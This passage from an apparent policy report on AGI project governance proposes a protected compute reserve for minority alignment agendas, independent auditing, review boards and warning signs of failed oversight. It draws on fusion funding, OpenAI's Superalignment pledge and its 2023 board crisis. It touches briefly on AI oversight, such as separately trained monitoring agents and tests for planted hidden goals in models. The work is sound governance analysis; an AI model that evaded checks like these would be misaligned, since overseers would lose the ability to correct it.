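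Experiments with people partly support the models. Wu and O'Connor describe one in which teams of six solved problems where later technologies built on earlier ones. Teams whose members saw every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. But in another experiment, sparse connections generally made groups worse at solving problems. Reviewing the field in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) concludes that diversity of search helps groups with difficult problems and matters little for easy ones. Alignment is probably among the difficult ones, since researchers cannot yet agree on what would count as success.

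The history of ulcer research offers less support for protecting minority research agendas than philosophers once thought. For decades, doctors treated stomach ulcers as mainly a problem of acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered in the 1980s that a bacterium was the major cause. Zollman argued in 2010 that a large study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer had ended research on bacteria in 1954 because its misleading result spread so widely. But *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) analysed the literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis.

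Earlier supporters of that hypothesis had blamed the wrong bacteria, and other scientists could not reproduce their results. Treatments that reduced acid also worked fairly well. The episode is therefore poor evidence that scientists shared too much information, but it shows how a useful treatment can draw attention away from a better explanation. Feedback training could likewise draw attention away from other alignment agendas, because it already improves the products that companies sell.

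Some problems call for more variety than a bandit model suggests. Wu and O'Connor imagine a drug that is worse than its rival on its own but very beneficial in combination with another therapy. Doctors who dropped it after a fair comparison would never find the combination. Similarly, interpretability could be a poor way to make a model behave well but the best way to check whether feedback training had worked.

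Variety can also last too long. In many of the models, the mechanisms that preserve diversity can split the community into camps that never agree, with some scientists testing the worse method indefinitely. Outsiders can also exploit the disagreement. Wu and O'Connor recall that tobacco interests funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. A contractor wanting to delay an expensive safety measure could point to a surviving minority agenda as proof that experts still disagree.

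### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the size of a reserve affects what a project can learn. Suppose a project runs 1,000 alignment experiments a year and knows from long experience that its favoured agenda succeeds 50 percent of the time. A minority agenda would succeed 55 percent of the time, but the chief scientist believes it is worse. Without a reserve, the minority agenda gets no experiments, so nobody discovers that the chief scientist is wrong.

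After n experiments, the minority agenda's measured success rate has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ n). A common rule is to take a difference seriously once it reaches two standard errors, which takes about 400 experiments for a gap of 5 percentage points.

Even then, the project has only a 50 percent chance of seeing a gap that large, because the measured rate is as likely to fall below 55 percent as above it. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 800 experiments. The last column of the table covers the opposite case, in which the chief scientist was right and the minority agenda succeeds only 45 percent of the time.

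| Reserved share | Experiments a year | Years to reach 400 | Years to reach 800 | Successes lost a year if the agenda is 5 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 8 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 25% | 250 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 12.5 |
| 40% | 400 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

A small reserve makes early reviews risky. With a 10 percent share, the better agenda would have run 100 experiments after a year, and there is about an 18 percent chance that no more than 50 of them would have succeeded. In that case, a leader who closed any agenda that was not ahead would close the better one, much as Zollman's researchers did.

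The project loses little by reserving resources for an agenda that turns out to be worse. Giving a 10 percent share to an agenda with a success rate 5 points lower loses about five successes a year, out of the 500 the project would otherwise have had. Running 400 experiments on that agenda loses 20 successes in total whatever the share, because a larger reserve loses more each year but finishes sooner.

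A larger reserve gives the project more time to use the results of testing the minority agenda. If that agenda proved better and took over all the experiments, it would produce 50 extra successes a year. In a four-year project, a 10 percent reserve reaches 400 experiments on the last day, which leaves no time to use the results. A 25 percent reserve reaches 400 with 2.4 years left, enough for 120 extra successes on top of the 20 gained during testing. Assuming the tests correctly identify the better agenda, the 25 percent reserve increases the expected number of successes if the minority agenda has more than a one in eight chance of being better.

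A short project therefore needs a larger reserve than a long one, although its leaders will feel less able to spare it. The project could also put most of the reserve at the start. With a 40 percent share, the minority team would complete the 400 experiments by the end of the first year, and its share could then fall. This would work only if the team had enough trained people to use that much computing power at once.

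The number of agendas in the reserve matters as much as its size. If five agendas split a 25 percent reserve equally, each would run 50 experiments a year and need eight years to reach 400. It would be better to support two properly, unless the others could do their early work on small models. The number of experiments needed also depends heavily on the size of the possible advantage. About 100 would reveal a 10-point gap, while a 1-point gap would take about 10,000. A reserve is therefore useful for finding large advantages quickly, but not worth having to look for tiny ones.

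Real agendas are more complicated than this example. Experiments differ in value, and a result from one agenda can be evidence about another. A young agenda may also improve with practice, so its first 100 experiments may understate what it can do. If AI systems took over much of the research, the project might run 10,000 experiments a year instead of 1,000, and a 10 percent reserve would reach 400 experiments in under five months. Most importantly, a failed alignment method could do far more harm than the loss of one success. That strengthens the case for a reserve, provided that the alternative would not fail for the same reason.

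### Fixed budgets, long grants and lotteries

Decision theorists have worked out how one person should balance exploring new options against using what already works. A good approximate strategy is to usually choose the option that looks best and occasionally try others, less often as evidence accumulates. Wu and O'Connor argue that funders can imitate this by giving most of their money to the most promising theories and systematically giving smaller amounts to less promising ones. They doubt that any real community could follow the ideal strategy exactly, partly because scientists disagree about which theories are promising.

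A funder also cannot easily move scientists between theories, because changing fields may require new equipment and years of retraining. Wu and O'Connor therefore suggest using long-term grants to protect laboratories that work on unpopular theories. Scientists in these laboratories accept a lower chance of making a discovery for everyone else's benefit, so it may be fair to compensate them. In an AGI project, compensation could include a guaranteed post on another team if the minority agenda failed. Without that guarantee, ambitious researchers would avoid work funded by the reserve, and weak results might be due more to the researchers who remained than to the idea.

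When reviewers cannot agree on which unpopular ideas deserve support, a lottery can choose among them. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* simulates a central funder choosing between projects on a "landscape" in which each point is a possible project and its height is the value of the result. Scientists move towards neighbouring projects of higher value, and when their grants end they compete with newcomers for more money. The funder chooses by one of several rules, including a lottery and a rule resembling peer review that predicts a proposal's value from similar past work.

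In the model, funding that included an element of chance did significantly better than peer review on large landscapes, because it supported more exploration far from familiar ground. The advantage depended on the landscape's size. The model also assumes that all scientists are equally skilled, which makes a lottery look better than it might be in practice.

Evidence from real grants gives another reason to consider allocating funds by chance. *Alternative Models of Research Funding*, by Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, cites a reanalysis of National Institutes of Health grants in which reviewers' scores predicted later success only for the top 2 percent of proposals. Between there and the top 20 percent, where funders usually draw the line, the scores had almost no predictive value. Yet in one competition, applicants just above the funding line later accumulated more than twice as much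 money as those just below it.

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how much risk a funder should take. Michael Polanyi defended peer review because it kept out "cranks and dabblers", though he accepted that it would sacrifice some original work. Donald Gillies replied that missing a rare, highly original project is worse than occasionally funding an implausible one. A common compromise is to reject clearly flawed proposals, perhaps fund a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. Wu and O'Connor favour a weighted draw, in which preferred approaches have a higher chance but others can still win. The screening needs care because reviewers who mark down novelty could remove unusual ideas before the draw.

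An AGI project could use such a lottery to fund small, early studies. It would be a poor way to allocate the reserve's one or two frontier-scale training runs. Good and bad luck would roughly even out over 50 small grants, but one unlucky draw for a training run could waste most of a year's reserve.

### A quarter for foundational research

The European blueprint from CFG would reserve at least 25 percent of the institution's resources, counting both computing power and spending on staff, for "foundational" programmes. CFG fears that money would otherwise drift towards quick wins and immediate applications.

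CFG divides research into four areas (foundational, scaling, applied and hardware) and argues that foundational work is at least as important as each of the others. Its 25 percent floor for foundational research is therefore an equal share, not an estimate of how much exploration the institution needs. If the floor applied to the institution's whole planned budget, foundational research would get at least €7.5 billion in the first three years, far more than minority alignment agendas have ever had.

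However, a floor for a category does not necessarily protect a minority agenda within it. CFG's examples of foundational research include interpretability, AI designs with mathematical guarantees, and systems that reason more reliably and make fewer things up. A leadership that cared mostly about products could meet the floor by spending the whole 25 percent on reliable reasoning, which customers would also value, and nothing on interpretability or mathematical guarantees. If the leadership favoured interpretability, most of the 25 percent would go to research that needed no protection.

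The category's boundaries are also loose. CFG allows a programme to belong to several areas at once, which makes sense scientifically but complicates the accounting. A large training run with a small interpretability team attached could count as both scaling and foundational work. If the institution counted the whole run towards the floor, it could reach 25 percent with very little foundational research. A charter should specify that only resources the foundational team controls count towards the floor.

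The floor still helps protect long-term research from the commercial pressure CFG describes, which is the demand for products. Protecting one scientific view from another requires a reserve defined in relation to what the leadership currently favours.

### Discretionary funds at laboratories and companies

Some organisations have let people below the funder choose part of the research. In 1948 the American manufacturer 3M began letting its scientists and engineers spend 15 percent of their time trying to invent anything they liked. Google gave researchers one day a week for the same purpose, which contributed to Gmail and Google Earth, according to Gigerenzer and colleagues.

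A leader cannot easily steer what researchers do with a free day for their own projects, because nobody has to approve their ideas. Free days suit research that needs little equipment, but an alignment researcher without chips could not test a method on a frontier model. Researchers with deadlines may also give up their free day, especially if their managers assess them only on their main work.

A larger scheme, Laboratory Directed Research and Development, lets each US national laboratory spend a small part of its budget on research that its own staff propose. For the three nuclear weapons laboratories, federal law sets the amount at 5 to 7 percent of the money they receive from the Department of Energy for national security work. Projects usually last up to three years. The legal minimum prevents the department from quietly reducing the fund to nothing, although Congress can change the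 rule. Congress lowered the maximum from 6 percent to 4 percent for the 2000 financial year and restored it to 6 percent a year later.

The scheme protects a laboratory's ideas from its funder's priorities but does little to protect researchers from their own leaders, because each laboratory's management chooses the projects. If an AGI project copied the scheme unchanged, the chief scientist would control the reserve. A chief scientist with broad interests might use it well, but one committed to a single paradigm could spend it on more work within that paradigm.

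### The funding of alternative fusion designs

Fusion research shows how vulnerable alternatives can be when they share a funder with the main programme. Most public money has gone to the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot gas. In the 1980s the US government spent about $372 million on a rival design at Livermore, the Mirror Fusion Test Facility. The government closed it in 1986, just after construction finished, without running the experiments it was built for.

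From the late 1990s the Department of Energy supported a range of smaller alternatives to tokamaks, but later withdrew much of this funding. In 2011 it stopped funding one, the Levitated Dipole Experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to concentrate on tokamaks. About four years later ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy research, put roughly $30 million into other neglected designs.

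The cuts may have been justified, since tokamaks had produced the best results and the shrinking budget could not pay for every design. But the government closed the mirror machine after paying for the equipment and before getting the evidence, so it did not find out whether the design would have worked. A reserve should therefore cover the cost of building an experiment and of running it through to its planned result. The later grants came from a second funder, which could support ideas the fusion office had dropped without first persuading that office it was wrong.

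### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the closest precedent for reserving computing power inside an AI developer, and also the least encouraging. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, with its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, as one of the two leaders. It pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be used over the next four years. The team reportedly never got close to that amount, and Jan Leike, its other leader, said that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

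The team worked on several agendas and had the chief scientist's support, so this was not a leader withholding resources from a rival. A charter that restrained only the chief scientist would not have prevented the shortage.

The wording of the pledge would have caused problems even in a company determined to keep it. The pledge referred to computing power secured by July 2023, so the amount promised would not grow with the company. If a project starts with 100 units of computing power, promises 20 of them, and doubles its capacity every year, it has 800 units after three years, and the promised 20 are only 2.5 percent of the total. The pledge also set no yearly amount, so a company could deliver almost nothing for three years and still say that the rest was coming in the fourth, when the early results would no longer be useful. OpenAI also asked no outsider to measure delivery, and the pledge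 was a public statement rather than a contract, with no penalty for breaking it.

### Deciding which agendas qualify

A charter could define a minority agenda by the resources it receives. For example, an agenda could qualify if it gets less than 5 percent of the computing power outside the reserve. Nobody would have to judge which ideas are unfashionable, and the qualifying agendas would change with the leadership's priorities. If a new chief scientist moved the project from feedback training to interpretability, feedback training could eventually qualify. A fixed list of minority agendas would soon be out of date, and the chief scientist should not write it.

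A leader could get around the rule by splitting a favoured agenda into small pieces, for example by creating six feedback-training teams with 4 percent each and calling each one a minority agenda. To prevent this, the charter could treat teams as one agenda if they depend on the same central assumption, such as that people or AI assistants can reliably recognise good answers. Applicants to the reserve would have to name an important assumption of the favoured approach that their own work does not need, and describe a result that would distinguish between the two approaches.

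The review board should decide disputed cases, since it already has to look for shared weaknesses across the portfolio. It will sometimes be wrong, because researchers can disagree about what their own methods assume. Sharing its reasons with all the project's scientists would at least let them challenge a bad classification.

An agenda should not qualify merely because few people believe in it. The project could ask applicants for a plausible account of how their work would make a powerful system safer, with some evidence from small models or theory. They would also need the same safety approval as anyone else before training a dangerous model. Wu and O'Connor point out that some tests do too much harm to justify the variety they add, and a reserve should not become a way around the project's other rules.

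### Controlling the reserve and checking delivery

The project's governing board should appoint a separate fund manager to run the reserve. If the review board awarded the money, it would later have to judge its own choices, and its members could develop favourites. The fund manager should come from outside the dominant research tradition if possible, and should have no power over the rest of the budget. The chief scientist could comment on applications but not veto them.

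Researchers funded by the reserve should answer to the fund manager for pay and promotion, so that the chief scientist cannot reassign them. They also need access to the project's strongest models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If the chief scientist can refuse access on security grounds, the charter should require the same clearance rules for everyone and let the review board settle disputes within days.

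A promise of "20 percent" can mean many things, so the charter has to define the measure. The total should include all the project's computing power, whoever owns the machines, and should rise as the project grows. The reserve should receive its share every quarter, in chips as good as everyone else's, because an hour on an old chip is worth less than an hour on a new one. If an experiment needs a large training run, 1,000 chips for a day are not a substitute for 100,000 chips at once, so the fund manager could save up small amounts for such a run and book it in advance.

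The cluster's job scheduler already records who used which chips and for how long. An auditor from outside the project should read those records directly instead of relying on management's summary. The auditor could also compare the number of staff in the reserve with the number promised, and check how long the reserve's jobs waited in the queue. The auditor should report to the researchers as well as the governing board, because the researchers will notice if the official figures do not match their experience.

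The charter should also specify what happens if the reserve receives less than it is due. If the reserve was due 100 units in a quarter and received 70, the missing 30 could come out of the main programme's allocation in the next quarter. This would not fully make up for the delay, since the research results would still arrive late. After two shortfalls in a row, the charter could bar the project from starting a new frontier training run until the reserve had received everything it was due. Executives who wanted that run would then have a reason to protect the reserve.

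Such strictness could waste computing power if the minority teams are not ready to use it. The fund manager should be able to lend spare capacity to the main programme, with a fixed date for its return. The fund manager must also decide what counts as spare, because a busy chief scientist will tend to claim that some of the reserve is.

### Ending support

Never ending support for any agenda would produce the lasting diversity that Wu and O'Connor warn about, but ending it after the first bad year would repeat the mistake of Zollman's four researchers. The worked example suggests tying support to the amount of evidence rather than to a date. If a fair comparison needs 400 experiments, the agenda should normally get support for all 400, whether they take one year or four.

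Before the work begins, the team and the fund manager should agree on what would count as failure. They could set an early stopping point for results so poor that luck is an unlikely explanation. In the example, if only 30 of the first 100 experiments succeeded, running the other 300 would be pointless, because an agenda with a true success rate of 55 percent would almost never do so badly. A result of 48 out of 100 would not justify stopping.

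Many alignment agendas will not produce a count of successes. For these, the fund manager could set two or three milestones, such as detecting a planted hidden goal in progressively larger models, and ask researchers from outside both agendas to judge the results. A team that missed a milestone could have one extension if it explained the failure and proposed a different test. The chief scientist should be able to submit evidence that an agenda has failed, but the fund manager should decide whether to close it, subject to appeal to the review board.

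When support for an agenda ends, its share should stay in the reserve and go to another minority agenda. If the chief scientist got the computing power back, the leadership would have an incentive to find fault with minority agendas. The project should also keep the closed team's data, code and records for anyone who later finds a better version of the idea, as eventually happened with the idea that bacteria cause ulcers.

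An agenda that succeeds should leave the reserve too, and draw on the main budget. The chief scientist may resist, so the governing board might have to require the transfer once the agreed tests are complete. Towards the end of the project, if several independent tests favour one method, the governing board could shrink the reserve on the review board's advice. It should keep enough to look for ways the winning method might still fail, since almost everyone on the project would be relying on that method by then.

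## Combining the checks in one charter and noticing when they fail

The reserve, like the other four checks, works only if the rest of the charter supports it. Hastings-Woodhouse makes a similar point about the safety features she proposes, some of which could work alone while others would have to start together.

### How the checks depend on one another

Suppose a chief scientist who favours feedback training wants to get rid of the project's interpretability team without arguing over its closure. The team's chips arrive late for two quarters. Three of its ten researchers accept jobs on the main programme. The team then misses a milestone, and the chief scientist proposes a merger.

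The review board can suspend the merger for two months, but if it sees only the missed milestone, it will probably conclude that the team is weak. A board without its own access to records needs a researcher to tell it about the late chips, and a researcher who expects to join the merged team next month has good reason to keep quiet. Job protection helps, but the dissenter also needs computing power to show what the method can do, and the reserve should supply it. But if the chief scientist appointed the fund manager, the manager may record the late chips as delivered.

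The damage would outlast the merger and limit the choice of the next chief scientist. When the first one's term ended, the search committee would find no candidate from another tradition who had recently run a large experiment, so despite the term limit it would replace one specialist in feedback training with another. Rival traditions need time to build a record, so the reserve has to start on the first day.

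Combining the checks also concentrates power in the review board. Under the clauses suggested so far, the board can suspend closures, choose the chair of each dissent panel, decide whether the project may punish a dissenter and determine which agendas qualify for the reserve. If three of its five members shared a paradigm, they could entrench it almost as thoroughly as a chief scientist could. A charter should therefore divide these jobs. Scientific academies could keep a list of panel chairs and draw one by lot for each case, and an inspector general could handle complaints of retaliation.

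All the checks could fail for the same reason. If each of the five had a 30 percent chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, all five would fail in about one project in 400 (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). But the founding governments appoint most of the people who operate the checks, and can leave seats empty or withhold money. If there were a 10 percent chance that they disabled every check this way because they feared losing a race, the total chance of all five failing would be at least 10 percent, however well each worked alone. Spreading appointments and funding over several governments would lower that risk, unless they all feared losing at the same time.

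### How OpenAI's board lost to its chief executive

OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. It was the board of the non-profit that controlled the company, and four of its six directors supported the decision. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to take the jobs unless the board resigned. Loyalty may not have been their only motive, because many hoped to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal but signed the staff letter and said he regretted his part. Within five days OpenAI announced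 Altman's return, and only one of the four directors who had voted against him kept a seat.

Later accounts suggest that the board had relied on a few insiders for its evidence. In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo criticising Altman, and that most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati also signed the staff letter. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought an inexperienced board had rushed the process. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman disputed her recollection.

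The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The firm found that the old board had acted within its authority, but had not conducted a full inquiry, warned important stakeholders or given Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence.

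A chief executive raises money and negotiates with partners, so their departure can endanger a company. A chief scientist usually has less influence over investors. OpenAI's staff did not revolt when Sutskever left six months after the board fired Altman, but this is weak evidence because Sutskever resigned. In a sole AGI project, staff would probably have no shares to sell and no Microsoft to join, so a threat to leave would be weaker. But the chief scientist would have hired many of them and would know more about the research than any minister. The governments would take the investors' place, and if they thought the chief scientist was their best hope of finishing first, the review board could lose as OpenAI's board did.

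A charter can prepare for such a conflict. The review board should have small powers it can use early, before dismissal seems the only remedy. It should gather its own evidence and, on the day it acts, show staff as much of that evidence as security allows. The charter should also settle who takes over if the chief scientist leaves suddenly, since OpenAI went through two interim chief executives in three days. A deputy from another research tradition could take over, although the departing leader's supporters might call that a coup.

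### When AI does much of the research

A threat to resign gives staff less leverage as AI becomes able to do more of their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how well the company's AI agents handle the research tasks staff give them. In October the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Staff had also changed which tasks they delegated, which could explain part of the rise.

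Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, instead measures the share of research and development that AI leads. AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic's model, Claude, led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate depends partly on Claude's own ratings.

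OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up very little of what the company's agents wrote. So far, automation has left intact the chief scientist's main power, which is choosing the research direction. Nobody has studied dissent in a laboratory where AI does most of the research, so the consequences for a charter can only be inferred.

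The most likely consequence is that fewer people would be in a position to object. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A ten-person interpretability team that made this trade would have six people left to notice and report a problem.

They might also hear less from one another. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Asking an agent is quicker, but a specialist who once would have heard about the same fault from five colleagues may now not hear about it.

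AI agents could make up for some of these lost observers by searching every experiment's records for results that conflict with the research plan. But agents trained with the chief scientist's favoured method might miss the same faults as its human supporters. The review board should therefore have its own agents, running on models trained differently if any exist.

Computing power would become the main resource to protect, because it would run the agents that do research as well as the experiments. In October the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The reserve should therefore cover agents as well as training runs. Otherwise, a minority team could receive every chip it was due and still have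 only a tenth of its rivals' research labour.

Computing power is also easy to move. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, Astra's computing power fell by 59 percent in the training workloads the company analysed, and other models took up about 85 percent of what Astra lost. If a review board suspended a plan, the chips would soon be put to other use too. A charter should specify where they go, because the leadership could otherwise send them to another team pursuing the same approach.

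Human reviewers would struggle to keep up with AI-accelerated research. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that research 30 times faster could need 30 times as many hours of review, and wants a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the project. The Rundown AI reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined an argument, and revised 14 others the same day. Outsiders could not examine a secret project's alignment results as they could those manuscripts.

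### A calendar for a four-year project

Fixed review dates alone may not suit research that keeps speeding up. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured the value of the agents that OpenAI's researchers use. If that use kept doubling every month, it would increase eightfold between two quarterly meetings. Spending on agents is not the same as progress, and it cannot double every month for long, but one quarter could contain far more research than the last. This calendar therefore has fixed dates, but certain events can bring a review forward.

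| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Six months before launch | Governments fill the review board and appoint the fund manager and auditor, then choose the chief scientist |
| Three months before launch | Two minority teams recruit; the chief scientist records which results would change the plan; the auditor tests access to the computing records |
| Launch | The reserve starts at 40 percent of computing power |
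| Every quarter | The auditor reports what the reserve received; the review board examines the whole portfolio and shows staff the warning signs |
| Month 12 | A deputy from another tradition starts; the reserve falls to 20 percent if the minority teams have finished their first comparison |
| Months 15–20 | Outside experts assess the chief scientist; the search committee shortlists two alternatives; the governing board decides on an extension |
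| Months 21–24 | Any successor works alongside the outgoing leader |
| Month 36 | The governing board decides whether the evidence justifies concentrating on one approach |
| Months 42–48 | Closing teams hand over their records; a small team keeps looking for faults in the chosen method |

The order of appointments before launch matters because governments would naturally ask a chief scientist who was appointed first for an opinion of everyone else. The board should search for a successor even if an extension looks certain, because without an alternative it will extend the term by default. The reserve's percentages come from an invented example, so founders should recalculate them for the experiments they expect to run.

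Besides closures, severe cuts and important failed experiments, the triggers for an extraordinary review should include two consecutive quarters in which the reserve falls short, a refusal to give records to the review board, and the sudden departure of the chief scientist or fund manager.

The charter could move the next regular meeting forward if effective computing power grows so fast that three months is too long to wait. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective computing power doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, it would double in 3.6 months and grow sixfold in 9.3 months (12 × log₁₀ of the multiple), so only OpenAI's rule would come close to a quarterly schedule.

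Another possible trigger is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set limits on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it for limits. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could therefore become much more capable at that stage without setting off the trigger, so a charter should not use loss alone.

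The chief scientist should also be able to call an extraordinary review, because scientific leaders do not always want to go faster. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September 2026. A chief scientist with similar worries might need the review board's support against impatient governments.

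Urgent findings also need a fast route to the board. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for relaying urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still rehearses sending these messages and aims to deliver them in under ten minutes. An AGI project could hold its first rehearsal before launch.

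### Six warning signs and how to game them

The auditor, not the chief scientist's staff, should calculate the warning signs. The levels in this table are starting points for discussion, and no study has tested them.

| Warning sign | Level that prompts questions | How a leader could game it | A harder measure to game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power delivered to the reserve | Below 90 percent of the promise in any quarter | Deliver old chips, or deliver everything in the last week | Usable hours each week, by type of chip |
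| Departures by agenda | One team's yearly rate is twice the project's | Transfer people so that nobody officially leaves | Count transfers, and interview everyone who moves |
| Board advice rejected | More than a third in a year | Accept the advice and do nothing | Count the advice in effect six months later |
| Private doubts without formal claims | A quarter of staff doubt the plan in an anonymous survey, but nobody files a claim | Reword the question, or hint that bad results will cost teams money | An outside body runs the survey with fixed wording |
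| Tests the favoured method fails | None in a year | Choose easy tests, or add trivial ones for it to fail | Rival teams write half the tests |
| Time taken to give the board records | More than five working days | Reply quickly with heavily edited documents | Record what is missing and whether it affects the findings |

Departures from small teams are hard to interpret. If 10 percent of researchers leave the project each year, a team of ten will lose three or more by chance in about 7 percent of years. With four such teams, there is about a 25 percent chance that at least one will lose that many in a given year. Three departures from one team in a year should therefore lead to interviews, but they are not enough to conclude that the leadership is driving people out.

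The review board can also distort a measure. If its members want a high acceptance rate, they may give only advice that the chief scientist already likes. A year without any rejected advice is therefore a reason to ask questions too.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why the board should keep track of missing evidence. The assessors examined internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative because it might help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A review board should have at least the same right when it reports to staff and funders.

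Some of these signs will also appear when a project converges for good reasons. Researchers may leave an agenda because it is failing, and a chief scientist may reject advice because it is bad. The record of failed tests is the most useful sign for distinguishing convergence for good reasons from a failure of the checks, because a better method should pass tests written by researchers who favor other methods.

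Each warning sign should also lead to a response. Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff to report a dangerous capability well before it reaches the level at which the project must stop. Similarly, one warning sign could prompt questions from the board, and two in the same quarter could start an extraordinary review.

### What the checks cost in time

By a rough estimate, the checks would take a little over six months, or 13 percent of the project. One change of leader might disrupt three months. If each team spent three days a quarter on reviews, that would take 48 of about 1,000 working days, or 2.3 months. Four extraordinary reviews that each stopped the main programme for a week would take about another month.

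The reserve slows the favoured agenda more. If total computing power stays constant, a reserve of 40 percent in the first year and 20 percent afterwards averages 25 percent over the 48-month project. If the agenda's progress depended entirely on computing power, it would complete about 31 months of work in that time after all these deductions. This overstates the loss, because the reserved chips would also produce research and teams can do some work during a review. For example, other research continued when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026.

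Suppose the project would lose two years if it discovered a fundamental fault in its alignment method only at the end. Counting time alone, a six-month delay from the checks would be worthwhile if there were more than about a one in four chance that they would catch such a fault early. A lower chance would be enough if the fault could lead to an irreversible loss of control.

Few governments with a rival three months behind them would find these figures persuasive. Founders should therefore decide in advance what the project may drop in an emergency. It could replace review meetings with written reports, shorten the overlap between leaders and postpone a handover once. It should keep the review board's access to records, the fund manager's independence and the protection of dissenters, because these take very little time and would be hard to restore afterward.
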